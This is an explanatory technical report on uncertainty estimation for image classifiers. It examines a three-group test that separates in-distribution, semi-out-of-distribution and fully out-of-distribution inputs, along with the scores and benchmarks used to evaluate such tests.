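# Testing whether uncertainty estimates separate in-distribution, semi-out-of-distribution and full-out-of-distribution inputs

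## Uncertainty scores and unfamiliar inputs

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier for handwritten digits, for example, learns from training examples to assign a picture to one of the ten digits. After training, it returns a digit for any picture, even a picture of a frog. An *uncertainty estimator* is a model, or an addition to one, that scores how uncertain each prediction is, so that a user can tell a well-founded answer from a guess.

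Researchers usually test uncertainty estimators on two groups of inputs, familiar and unfamiliar. In *Be Bayesian by Attachments to Catch More Uncertainty*, Shen, Pan and colleagues (2023) proposed a test with three groups: inputs like the training data, inputs with the same kind of content in an unfamiliar form, and inputs unrelated to the task. Their test builds on the two-group tests and on the probabilities that an ordinary classifier produces.

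Familiar inputs, meaning those of the kind that made up the training data, are called *in-distribution* (ID). All others are *out-of-distribution* (OOD), but authors differ on how broadly they use that term. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) give the example of a training set of cats and dogs. Foxes, ducks and houses are OOD for it, and so are dogs of a breed that the training set lacks. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the detection task more narrowly, as finding inputs that differ in meaning and so should get no prediction. On that description, there is no reason to reject a dog of a new breed, because it is still a dog. The three-group test needs the broad sense, in which an OOD input may differ from the training data in content, form or both.

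### From an input to class probabilities

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces one raw number for each class, the *logit*. A function named softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. Take a classifier with three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, with a sum of 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the first class, whose probability of 0.67 is the *maximum softmax probability*. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this value in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as a baseline score for detecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs. A low value counts as high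 uncertainty, so one minus the maximum, here 0.33, can serve as the uncertainty score. Other scores include the entropy of the whole list of probabilities.

Doubling the logits in the example to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87, although the order of the classes and the relative gaps between their logits stay the same. Subtracting 10 from each of the original logits, which gives −8, −9 and −10, leaves the probabilities at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If every class fits badly but one fits slightly less badly than the rest, softmax still divides the full probability among the known classes, because it cannot assign any to "none of these".

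### Confidence far from the training data

Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because it relies on the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, which Salehi and colleagues call the closed-set assumption. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed pure random noise to a digit classifier, its highest class probability averaged 91%. They attribute such high values to the exponential in the softmax, which turns a small difference between logits into a large difference between probabilities.

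*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's top probability to 1, under a mild condition on the network's weights. ReLU units, which are very common, pass positive values on unchanged and set negative values to zero. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When all the pixel values of an input $x$ are multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one region, where the logit for class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$ with fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. The gap between the largest logit and the others then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the top probability tends to 1.

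Real images have pixel values in a bounded range, which limits how far they can be scaled up, so Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to them. Their experiments suggest that the limited pixel range gives little protection. They scaled up random noise until each classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of only 1.5 for the digit classifier. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, 98.7% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%.

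Results are more mixed for noise without such scaling. Hein and colleagues trained a digit network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is known to curb overconfidence, and its confidence on smoothed noise averaged 46%. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an average of 91% with a different network and a different kind of noise. Networks can therefore be highly confident on meaningless inputs, but how confident they are depends on the network and the input. A score that averages high on noise can still be useful for detection, which depends on how inputs rank against each other. In the experiment with the 91% average, real digits mostly scored higher still, so the scores could separate noise from digits fairly well.

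### Two-way detection with one threshold

OOD detection usually uses that ranking to make a yes-or-no decision. Given an uncertainty score $s(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$, the detector accepts the input as ID if $s(x) < \lambda$ and rejects it as OOD otherwise. Valdenegro-Toro presents the task this way, as binary classification.

Accuracy is a poor measure of such a detector because it changes with $\lambda$ and with the proportion of ID inputs. If 99 inputs in 100 are ID, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate. The most common measure, the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC), avoids both problems. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more uncertain than a random ID input. The AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 when every OOD input scores as more uncertain than every ID input.

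Suppose three ID images have uncertainties of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40, and three OOD images have 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. Of the nine possible pairs of an OOD image and an ID image, the OOD image is more uncertain in all but one, the pair of 0.30 and 0.40. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half. The curve in the name comes from an equivalent calculation, which plots the share of one group correctly accepted against the share of the other wrongly accepted at every threshold, and measures the area underneath.

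A detector in use has one threshold, though, and the *false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate* describes its errors at that threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats ID inputs as the positives. The experimenter sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then measures the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. A lower share is better. For example, if nineteen of twenty ID images have an uncertainty of 0.30 or less and the twentieth has 0.60, a threshold of 0.30 accepts 95% of them. If ten OOD images score 0.05, 0.12, 0.25, 0.33, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.81, the detector accepts the first three, so the false-positive rate is 30%.

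"False-positive rate" can refer to two different errors, because papers differ on which group they treat as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) keeps Liang's convention, in which a false positive is an OOD input accepted as ID. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, a false positive is a clean input that sets off the alarm. (Swapping the groups leaves the AUROC unchanged.) Shen and colleagues report the true-negative rate at 95% true-positive rate, which is 100% minus Liang's figure. For the maximum softmax probability, with handwritten digits as ID and house-number digits as OOD, they give 90.1%, so 9.9% of the house numbers are accepted as ID.

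Hein and colleagues measured both quantities for ordinarily trained classifiers, with the maximum softmax probability as the score:

| Training data | OOD data | Mean confidence on OOD data | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Grey photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.492 | 0.996 | 0.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.654 | 0.972 | 12.1% |
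| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 0.821 | 0.883 | 37.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.850 | 78.3% |

With an AUROC of 0.85, the photograph classifier still accepts more than three quarters of the house numbers as in-distribution at the usual threshold. In the rows for handwritten digits, the classifier is much more confident about letters, which look like handwriting, than about trousers, although neither belongs to any of the ten classes.

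These results are still far better than chance. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that softmax confidence gets an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99 across datasets and architectures, whereas a score with no information about unfamiliarity should get 0.5. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points.

Part of their explanation is that a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its training classes. An unfamiliar picture has few of those features, or has them in odd combinations, so activity in the final layer tends to be weaker. Weaker activity shrinks the logits, which flattens the probabilities and raises the uncertainty, the reverse of the doubling example above. Detection also depends on how the final layer's weights are arranged. When Pearce and colleagues froze them in poor arrangements,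 a small digit network kept its accuracy of about 99.5% but lost much of its ability to detect pictures of clothing as unfamiliar.

They also measured what causes softmax confidence to fail. The runaway extrapolation described by Hein's theorem mattered less than overlap, where OOD inputs land among the training data in the final layer. This suggests that inputs sharing features with a known class will be difficult. For a model trained on handwritten digits, a printed 7 would be harder to detect as OOD than a frog, because it has much the same strokes as a handwritten 7.

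### Three answers instead of two

Shen and colleagues start with the example of a printed digit given to a system that reads handwritten digits. The system should classify handwritten digits as usual. The printed digit is outside the training data, but the system may well classify it correctly, so it should give its answer with a notice. A picture of an animal has no correct answer among the ten digits, so the system should reject it and issue a warning. The uncertainty for the printed digit should therefore lie between the uncertainty for a handwritten digit and that for an animal.

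A two-way detector cannot separate semi-OOD from full-OOD inputs. It counts both printed digits and animals as OOD and discards them, including the digits that the classifier would have read correctly. Adding a second threshold helps only if the scores also separate print from animals. If uncertainties were around 0.05 for handwriting, 0.4 for print and 0.8 for animals, cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.6 would sort the inputs properly. If print and animals both scored 0.8, no cut-off could separate them, even though the AUROC for handwriting against everything else would be a perfect 1.

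Shen and colleagues direct this criticism at outlier exposure, a training method that shows the classifier unrelated images and gives them all the same target, equal probability for every class. They argue that treating these images uniformly helps with detection but hinders uncertainty estimation. In their alternative, they assume that predictions on the middle group are worth keeping. They expect accuracy on that group to fall but not collapse, because deep networks generalise. How useful the notice is in practice depends on how far that holds for a given model and change of style.

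### The images and the order of the test

Four public datasets supply most of the pictures in this work:

- **MNIST** contains handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels.
- **SVHN** contains digits from house numbers in street photographs, cropped to 32 by 32 pixels in colour; TensorFlow lists 73,257 for training, 26,032 for testing and 531,131 extra.
- **CIFAR-10** contains 60,000 colour images, also 32 by 32, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, among them cats, dogs, frogs and trucks, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes it.
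- **CIFAR-100** has the same number and size of images but 100 classes with 600 images each, including tigers and wolves.

The test of Shen and colleagues combines them in four steps.

1. The experimenter chooses three groups of images. In one experiment MNIST is the ID group, SVHN the middle group and CIFAR-10 the unrelated group. In another, cats and dogs are ID, tigers and wolves take the middle place, and other CIFAR images are the unrelated group.
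2. The model under test processes all the images, and its maximum softmax probability on each one becomes that image's score.
3. A clustering method sorts the scores into three clusters by their values alone, without access to the group each image came from.
4. The experimenter compares the clusters with the true groups in a confusion matrix, which has a row for each group and a column for each cluster, and plots the scores of each group as a density histogram to see where they overlap.

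## Dividing inputs into three regimes

A test of three groups needs a rule for which group, or *regime*, each input belongs to. Shen and colleagues define the regimes with probability densities. They assume that each class has its own distribution over images, so a clear picture of a 7 has a high density under the distribution for sevens and a low one under the distribution for twos. Write $f_i(x)$ for the density of image $x$ under class $i$. Two positive constants, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, then separate the regimes:

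- **Full-OOD:** no class density exceeds $\varepsilon$, so $f_i(x) \le \varepsilon$ for every class $i$.
- **ID:** the density of some class $i$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ and also beats every other class by more than $\delta$, so $f_i(x) > f_j(x) + \delta$ for all $j \ne i$.
- **Semi-OOD:** at least one class density exceeds $\varepsilon$, but no class beats all the others by more than $\delta$.

Every input falls into exactly one regime. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets how much an image must resemble some class to count as related to the task, and $\delta$ sets how much more it must resemble one class than any other.

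Shen and colleagues also describe the regimes in words, for a model of handwritten digits. The ID regime is MNIST, the semi-OOD regime is all digit images in other styles, such as the house numbers in SVHN, and the full-OOD regime is every image that isn't of a digit.

### Ambiguity and style

The formulas don't always match the verbal definitions. The table below shows where they differ, using invented densities with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$.

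| Image | Highest class density | Next highest | Regime by formula | Regime by description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear MNIST 7 | 0.90 | 0.02 | ID | ID |
| MNIST digit halfway between 4 and 9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Semi-OOD | ID |
| House-number 7, close match | 0.35 | 0.01 | ID | Semi-OOD |
| House-number 7, weak match | 0.15 | 0.01 | Semi-OOD | Semi-OOD |
| Frog | 0.001 | 0.001 | Full-OOD | Full-OOD |

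The formula measures ambiguity between classes, whereas the description is about style. The digit that could be a 4 or a 9 comes from MNIST and is in the usual handwriting, but the formula classifies it as semi-OOD because neither class leads by 0.2. The house number has an unfamiliar style, but it is clearly a 7, so the formula classifies it as ID.

Shen and colleagues connect the two by supposing that an image without the MNIST style has about the same density under several classes. That doesn't follow in general, because a 7 in an odd typeface can still be perfectly distinct from a 2. A weaker connection can hold, but only if $\delta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. If an unfamiliar style lowers all the densities together, the gaps between them shrink too, which is enough to make the weakly matching 7 in the table semi-OOD. With both constants at 0.1, the same 7 is ID because its highest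 density exceeds the next by 0.14. The same is true of any other digit with a density above $\varepsilon$ under one class and almost none under the rest.

A handwritten letter O causes a different problem. The model has no class for letters, but the image would have a high density under the class for zeros, so the formula would classify it as in-distribution.

No one can settle such cases by looking up $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Shen and colleagues call these constants abstract and say that the nature of the training data determines the boundaries, rather than a choice of values. In their experiments, they compute no densities and assign whole datasets to regimes, so every MNIST image counts as ID. The test therefore follows the verbal description of the regimes rather than the formula. If a model gives the digit between 4 and 9 an intermediate uncertainty, as the formula would suggest,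 the test counts that as an error unless the image's score is among the extreme ones they remove beforehand.

### Label variance from one regime to the next

Shen and colleagues support the order of the regimes with their Theorem 6. They write the label of an image as a list of $K$ entries, one per class, with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. If the image belongs to class $i$ with probability $p_i$, entry $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. By the theorem, this variance is lower for an ID image than for a full-OOD image, for every class.

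The proof first uses Bayes' rule to show that, when all classes are equally common, the probability of class $i$ for an ID image is that class's share of the total density, $p_i = f_i(x) / \sum_j f_j(x)$. For a full-OOD image, Shen and colleagues assume that the densities are too low to carry any information about the class, so each class has probability $1/K$. They argue that in an ID image the most probable class has a probability above $1/K$ and every other class is below it, and conclude that all $K$ variances are lower than in the full-OOD case.

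The conclusion can fail for the leading class. This check and the ones below are this report's own calculations. The variance $p(1-p)$ rises until $p$ reaches one half and then falls, so a class with a probability above $1/K$ can have a larger variance than a class at $1/K$. With ten classes, a full-OOD image has $p_i = 0.1$ and a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ for each class. An ID image whose leading class has a probability of 0.8 has a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ for that class, nearly twice as high. The inequality holds for the leading class only when its probability exceeds $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.9 here. With two classes the theorem is correct, because $1/K$ is then one half, where the variance peaks.

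The claim about the other classes can also be false. If an image has probabilities of 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 9, the 4 can lead by more than $\delta$, but the probability for the 9 is still well above 0.1 and its variance is 0.21.

Adding up the variances over all classes repairs the comparison between ID and full-OOD inputs. The sum is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i(1-p_i) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i^2$$

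The sum of squared probabilities is smallest when the probabilities are equal, so a full-OOD image has the largest total variance, $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.9 for ten classes. An ID image always has a leading class, so its total is lower. If the leading class has probability 0.8 and the other nine share the remaining 0.2 equally, the total is about 0.36.

Shen and colleagues add, without proof, that the variance for semi-OOD data lies between those for ID and full-OOD data. Even the total variance doesn't always follow this order for individual images. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$ as before, an image with a density of 0.30 under one class and 0.05 under each of the other nine is ID. Its class probabilities are 0.4 for the first class and 0.067 for each of the others, so its total variance is 0.8. An image with a density of 0.5 under both 4 and 9 and zero under the other classes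 is semi-OOD, but its total variance is only 0.5. The order may still hold on average, depending on the data.

The theorem also concerns the true labels, whereas the test measures a network's output. A network can be highly confident about an image that has no correct label, as the experiments with noise showed. The corrected theorem therefore describes, at most, how an ideal uncertainty score would rank ID against full-OOD inputs.

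### Content and form as two axes

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) divides unfamiliar inputs differently, by how they differ from the training data. In a *semantic shift*, new categories appear. In a *covariate shift*, the categories stay the same but other features of the images change, for example when a system trained on daytime images runs at night. The two shifts are independent, so an input can show either or both.

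Semi-OOD inputs have only a covariate shift, while full-OOD inputs have a semantic shift, with or without a covariate shift. For a model trained on handwritten digits, a house number is semi-OOD, and a handwritten letter and a photograph of a frog are both full-OOD. However, the letter is much closer to the training data than the frog is, and it looks more like the training data than the house number does.

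The three-group test puts all the regimes on a single scale of uncertainty, where every full-OOD input should score above every semi-OOD one. Hein and colleagues found that a digit network was much more confident about handwritten letters than about greyscale photographs. How well full-OOD inputs separate from semi-OOD ones will therefore depend on which full-OOD inputs the experimenter picks, and CIFAR-10 photographs are an easy case for a digit model.

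Detection scores can even rate many semi-OOD inputs as uncertain as full-OOD inputs, or more uncertain. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tests this for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It compares images in a changed style (semi-OOD) with images of new classes (full-OOD), at similar visual distances from the training data. Modern detectors were clearly better at flagging the images in a changed style. They couldn't flag a large share of the new classes without also flagging a large share of the familiar classes in unfamiliar form.

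The semi-OOD regime also contains different kinds of shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) goes beyond separating covariate from semantic shifts and focuses on differences within each type, because the risks and remedies differ. For a digit model, a noisy image and a digit in an unfamiliar typeface would both be semi-OOD, but removing the noise may be enough to fix the first and does nothing for the second.

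### Near-OOD and far-OOD

The most common finer division applies only to inputs from new classes. *Near-OOD* inputs come from classes close in meaning to the training classes, and *far-OOD* inputs come from more distant ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of nearly 40 detection methods, uses this division throughout. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, its near-OOD group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, because these also show specific objects. Its far-OOD group contains MNIST, SVHN, textures and scenes.

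Both groups are full-OOD by Shen and colleagues' definition, because none of the pictures should fit a training class. To ensure this, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Near-OOD inputs therefore differ from semi-OOD inputs, which do have a correct answer among the model's classes.

For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues couldn't group datasets by meaning, because its 1,000 classes are so diverse that almost anything is close to one of them. They instead used detector performance, labelling the harder datasets near-OOD and the easier ones far-OOD. The gap in difficulty between the two groups therefore comes partly from how they made the groups, so it isn't independent evidence that closeness in meaning makes detection hard.

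Researchers disagree about how to treat semi-OOD inputs, which are shifted images of known classes. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) write in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that earlier work either left these images out of the test or treated them as OOD, which contradicts the aim of generalizing beyond the training data. They propose four groups: training ID, covariate-shifted ID, near-OOD and far-OOD. A good detector should accept the first two and reject the others. Their scoring method combines a measure based on high-level features with one based on low-level image statistics, so that style cancels out and only content affects the score.

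Zhang and colleagues adopt the same setting and add the shifted images to the ID test set. In their example, a blurry dog should still be recognised as a dog. Adding these images made the task much harder for all the methods they tried. Their general definition of OOD doesn't quite fit this practice. They define a distribution as OOD if nearly all of it lies where the training distribution has almost no probability. Colour photographs of house numbers, like those in SVHN, practically never occur in MNIST, so SVHN would be OOD for a model trained on MNIST, even though its images belong to known classes and would count as ID in the full-spectrum setting.

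### Near, mid and far by measured distance

Another three-way division also covers only new classes. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) sorted OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training data. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to turn each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Then they computed four distances for each OOD dataset. Two compare the whole dataset with the whole training set. The other two measure the average distance from the OOD images to the nearest training class, represented either by the average embedding of that class's images or by captions that name it.

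The CLIP grouping puts the four distances on a common scale and then clusters whole datasets with k-means, which splits data into k groups to minimize squared distances to the group means. It does not use the classifier under test. Shen and colleagues instead cluster a model's uncertainty scores for single images.

For CIFAR-10, the house-number dataset SVHN was in the mid group. As a whole, SVHN was further from CIFAR-10 than any other dataset, with a Fréchet distance (which compares the means and spreads of two sets of embeddings) of 0.70. But its images were only moderately far from the nearest class average, at 0.86, compared with 1.15 for scenes in Places365. For a model trained on Tiny ImageNet, SVHN was the clear outlier on both distances between whole datasets and was the only dataset in the far group.

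The same dataset can thus belong to very different groups, depending on the training data and the scheme:

| Training data | New inputs | Regime | OpenOOD group | CLIP-distance group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | Semi-OOD | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Full-OOD | Far | Mid |
| Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | Full-OOD | – | Far |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Full-OOD | Near | Near |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | Full-OOD | Far | Far |

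Shen and colleagues assigned only the first entry in the regime column themselves. The others follow from their description in words.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also repeated their analysis with only the near and far groups of OpenOOD, and found that the two-group split hid differences between detection methods. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight methods tied statistically for first place on the far group. With three groups, kernel PCA reconstruction error led on the mid group, and Residual and ViM led on the far group. With a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the near and far groups had the same three leading methods in the two-group analysis, but the leaders changed with distance in the three-group analysis.

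Part of the contrast may come from other differences between the analyses. To match OpenOOD, the two-group analysis left out three scene datasets that belong to the mid group for the CIFAR models, and it covered 20 methods instead of 22. The distances themselves also give only slight support for three groups over two. The silhouette score, a common measure of how well separated clusters are, averaged 0.46 for three groups and 0.45 for two. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier caution that distance in CLIP may not match how hard a dataset is for a particular classifier. For example, a classifier that relies on background or texture can be confident about a supposedly far dataset that shares those cues with a training class.

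### Tigers and wolves

The second experiment of Shen and colleagues uses tigers and wolves as the middle group for cats and dogs, which doesn't fit their description of the middle regime. The classes change, but the style hardly does, because all the pictures come from the two CIFAR collections. In OpenOOD's terms, tigers and wolves would be near-OOD for a model of cats and dogs.

One could defend the choice by reading "cat" and "dog" broadly, as "feline" and "canine". Tigers and wolves would then be unfamiliar members of known classes, much like dogs of a breed that the training set lacks. With ordinary pet labels, though, a tiger has no correct answer, and a system that reports "cat" with a notice is wrong.

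The house-number experiment therefore tests whether an estimator responds to a change of form when the content stays the same, and the tiger and wolf experiment tests whether it responds to a change of content when the form stays the same. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. One of the estimators that Shen and colleagues compared sorted 98.7% of the images correctly in the second experiment but only 65.5% in the first.

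### Should correct predictions be uncertain?

The main objection to the three-group test is that it penalizes models that generalize well to a change of style. A model that classifies nearly all printed digits correctly should be confident about them, but the test requires its uncertainty to be intermediate.

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) propose a *model-specific* alternative. The system should accept every input that the deployed classifier labels correctly, whatever its style, and reject every input that it labels incorrectly. It should therefore reject all inputs from new classes, because none of the available labels is correct, as well as ordinary ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

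They treat two earlier positions as special cases. Rejecting all shifted images of known classes would be right if the classifier always got them wrong, and accepting them all, as Yang and colleagues propose, would be right if it always classified them correctly. Real classifiers get some right and some wrong, so this middle group should be split.

A split of that kind would do badly in Shen and colleagues' test. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 printed digits correctly and gives each of these an uncertainty of 0.05, the same as for handwriting. It gives the 100 misread digits 0.8, the same as for animals. These scores would be very useful to a user, since a single cut-off would separate the right answers from the wrong ones. But no printed digit has an intermediate score, so there is no middle cluster. Another model that makes the same 100 errors but gives all 1,000 printed digits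 an uncertainty of 0.4 would pass the test perfectly, although its scores wouldn't help find the errors.

But accuracy usually falls on such inputs, and a model's output often doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a classifier reads 99% of handwritten digits correctly but only 70% of house numbers, and its output doesn't distinguish the correct readings from the wrong ones. A confidence of about 0.7 on every house number is then accurate, and 0.99 would be too high. Averly and Chao themselves note that accuracy often drops sharply when the style or domain of the images changes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* likewise gives expected performance loss as the reason for flagging the night-time images.

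The reply is weaker when accuracy drops less, and the size of the drop varies. With a mild shift, such as a newly collected test set for ImageNet, Averly and Chao expect the classifier to get many of the images right. They also found that the more accurate a classifier is on shifted images, the easier it is to detect the ones it gets wrong. For good models, then, it is less plausible that right and wrong answers look alike, and giving them all the same middling score discards useful information. Shen and colleagues state high accuracy on semi-OOD data as one aim of their training method, but higher accuracy weakens the case for the uncertainty that their test rewards.

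Shen and colleagues could answer that uncertainty should reflect unfamiliarity as well as the chance of error. A user may want to know that an input is unusual even when the answer is probably right, since a classifier's accuracy on handwriting is weak evidence of its accuracy on print. Existing detectors do respond to unfamiliarity. In *ImageNet-OOD*, a modest covariate shift lowered the scores of three detectors until they ranked above only 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4% of the new-class samples, although neither the correct label nor the model's prediction had changed. But this defence is hard to reconcile with the score that Shen and colleagues chose. They use the maximum softmax probability, which they say is usually interpreted as the probability that the input belongs to the predicted class. On that interpretation, a correct and reliable answer should have a high value.

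Measuring accuracy on the semi-OOD set would largely settle the matter for a given model. SVHN has labels, so this takes no new data, but Shen and colleagues report no accuracy for their MNIST models on house numbers. If accuracy were close to the 99.5% that their estimator reaches on MNIST, the objection would hold and the test would penalize justified confidence. If it were close to 10%, the rate for guessing among ten digits, the model would be no more able to classify house numbers than frogs, and it should give them a high uncertainty. An accuracy in between would support an intermediate uncertainty, and the average confidence on the house numbers should then roughly match the accuracy.

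Averages can't show whether a model separates its right answers from its wrong ones within the group. To test this, Averly and Chao set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of the correctly classified ID images, then check which shifted images it accepts. Suppose a classifier gets 700 of 1,000 house numbers right and the system accepts 650 of them, including 600 of the correct ones. Its precision is 600/650, or 92%, and its recall is 600/700, or 86%. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.89. If the system accepted everything, the F1 score would be 0.82, so the uncertainty scores in this example help only a little.

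For the tigers and wolves, nobody can compute either figure without first deciding whether "cat" is a correct answer for a tiger.

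## The scores and the estimators that produce them

The clustering test could use several scores besides the maximum softmax probability, and they don't always rank images in the same order.

### Maximum softmax probability and entropy

The maximum softmax probability, $c = \max_i p_i$ for class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, ranges from $1/K$ to 1. The two experiments of Shen and colleagues therefore have different scales, from 0.1 to 1 for the ten digits and from 0.5 to 1 for cats and dogs. A score of 0.55 means that the classifier is almost guessing between cats and dogs, but for digits it means that one digit is more probable than the other nine together. Rescaling with $(c - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$ would put both tasks on a range from 0 to 1, where 0.55 becomes 0.1 for cats and dogs and 0.5 for digits. This would align only the end points, and Shen and colleagues use the raw values.

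*Predictive entropy* uses the whole list of probabilities:

$$H[p] = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and $\log_2 K$ bits when all $K$ classes are equally probable, which is 3.32 bits for ten classes and 1 bit for two. With two classes, entropy and the maximum probability always rank images the same way, but with ten they can differ. For example, if one image gets 0.5 for a 4 and 0.5 for a 9, and another gets 0.5 for a 4 and about 0.056 for each of the other digits, both have a maximum of 0.5, but their entropies are 1 bit and 2.58 bits. The clustering test cannot detect this difference between probability split across two digits and probability spread over all ten.

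### Disagreement between models

Neither score shows why a prediction is uncertain, and researchers usually distinguish two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a digit that could be read as a 4 or a 9, and more training data does not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, and adding similar examples to the training set reduces it.

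To estimate the two separately, most methods need several models. A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different starting weights. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, and each draw from that distribution is a slightly different network. If $M$ such models give the probability lists $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ with average $\bar p$, the entropy of the average has two parts:

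$$H[\bar p] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p^{(m)}] + I$$

The first part, the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder $I$ is the *mutual information* between the prediction and the model's parameters, and it estimates epistemic uncertainty. $I$ is zero when all the models agree and grows as they disagree more.

Two pairs of models for a two-class task show what the average conceals:

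| Model outputs | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The maximum probability of the average is 0.5 in both rows, so the clustering test would treat the two images as identical. In the first row, both models' predictions indicate that the image is ambiguous. In the second, the models confidently predict different classes, which suggests that the training data did not determine the correct class. *JUCAL* (2026), a method that calibrates the two kinds of uncertainty separately, compares the first case to several doctors who all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis.

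Mutual information is one number for the whole prediction. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide it among the classes. Their approximation gives class $k$ the share $\sigma_k^2 / (2\mu_k)$, where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance of that class's probability across the models. These shares can distinguish two medical images with the same total, such as one where the models disagree about two harmless conditions and one where they disagree about a harmless and a dangerous condition.

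The number of models also limits the score. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, point out that disagreement in an equally weighted ensemble of $M$ models can add at most $\log M$ to the entropy. The limit is 1 bit for two models, which the second row of the table already reaches, and 2.32 bits for five. Inputs that differ in how unfamiliar they are may therefore get similar scores near the limit, which is a problem for any test that needs full-OOD inputs to score above semi-OOD ones.

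### Distance in feature space

A fourth kind of score bypasses the class probabilities. Before its last layer, a network turns an image into a list of numbers $z$, its *features*. If $\mu_k$ is the average feature list of class $k$ in the training data and $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within classes, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

$$d(z) = \min_k \sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)}$$

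A large distance counts as high uncertainty. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) uses a closely related score, the density of $z$ under a mixture of Gaussians with one Gaussian per class. A low density means few training images had similar features. The method needs only one trained network and one pass per image.

Such scores fail when the network maps OOD images to the same features as ID images, a problem called *feature collapse*, because no distance between features can then separate them. Mukhoti and colleagues try to prevent this with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, and with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch differences between inputs.

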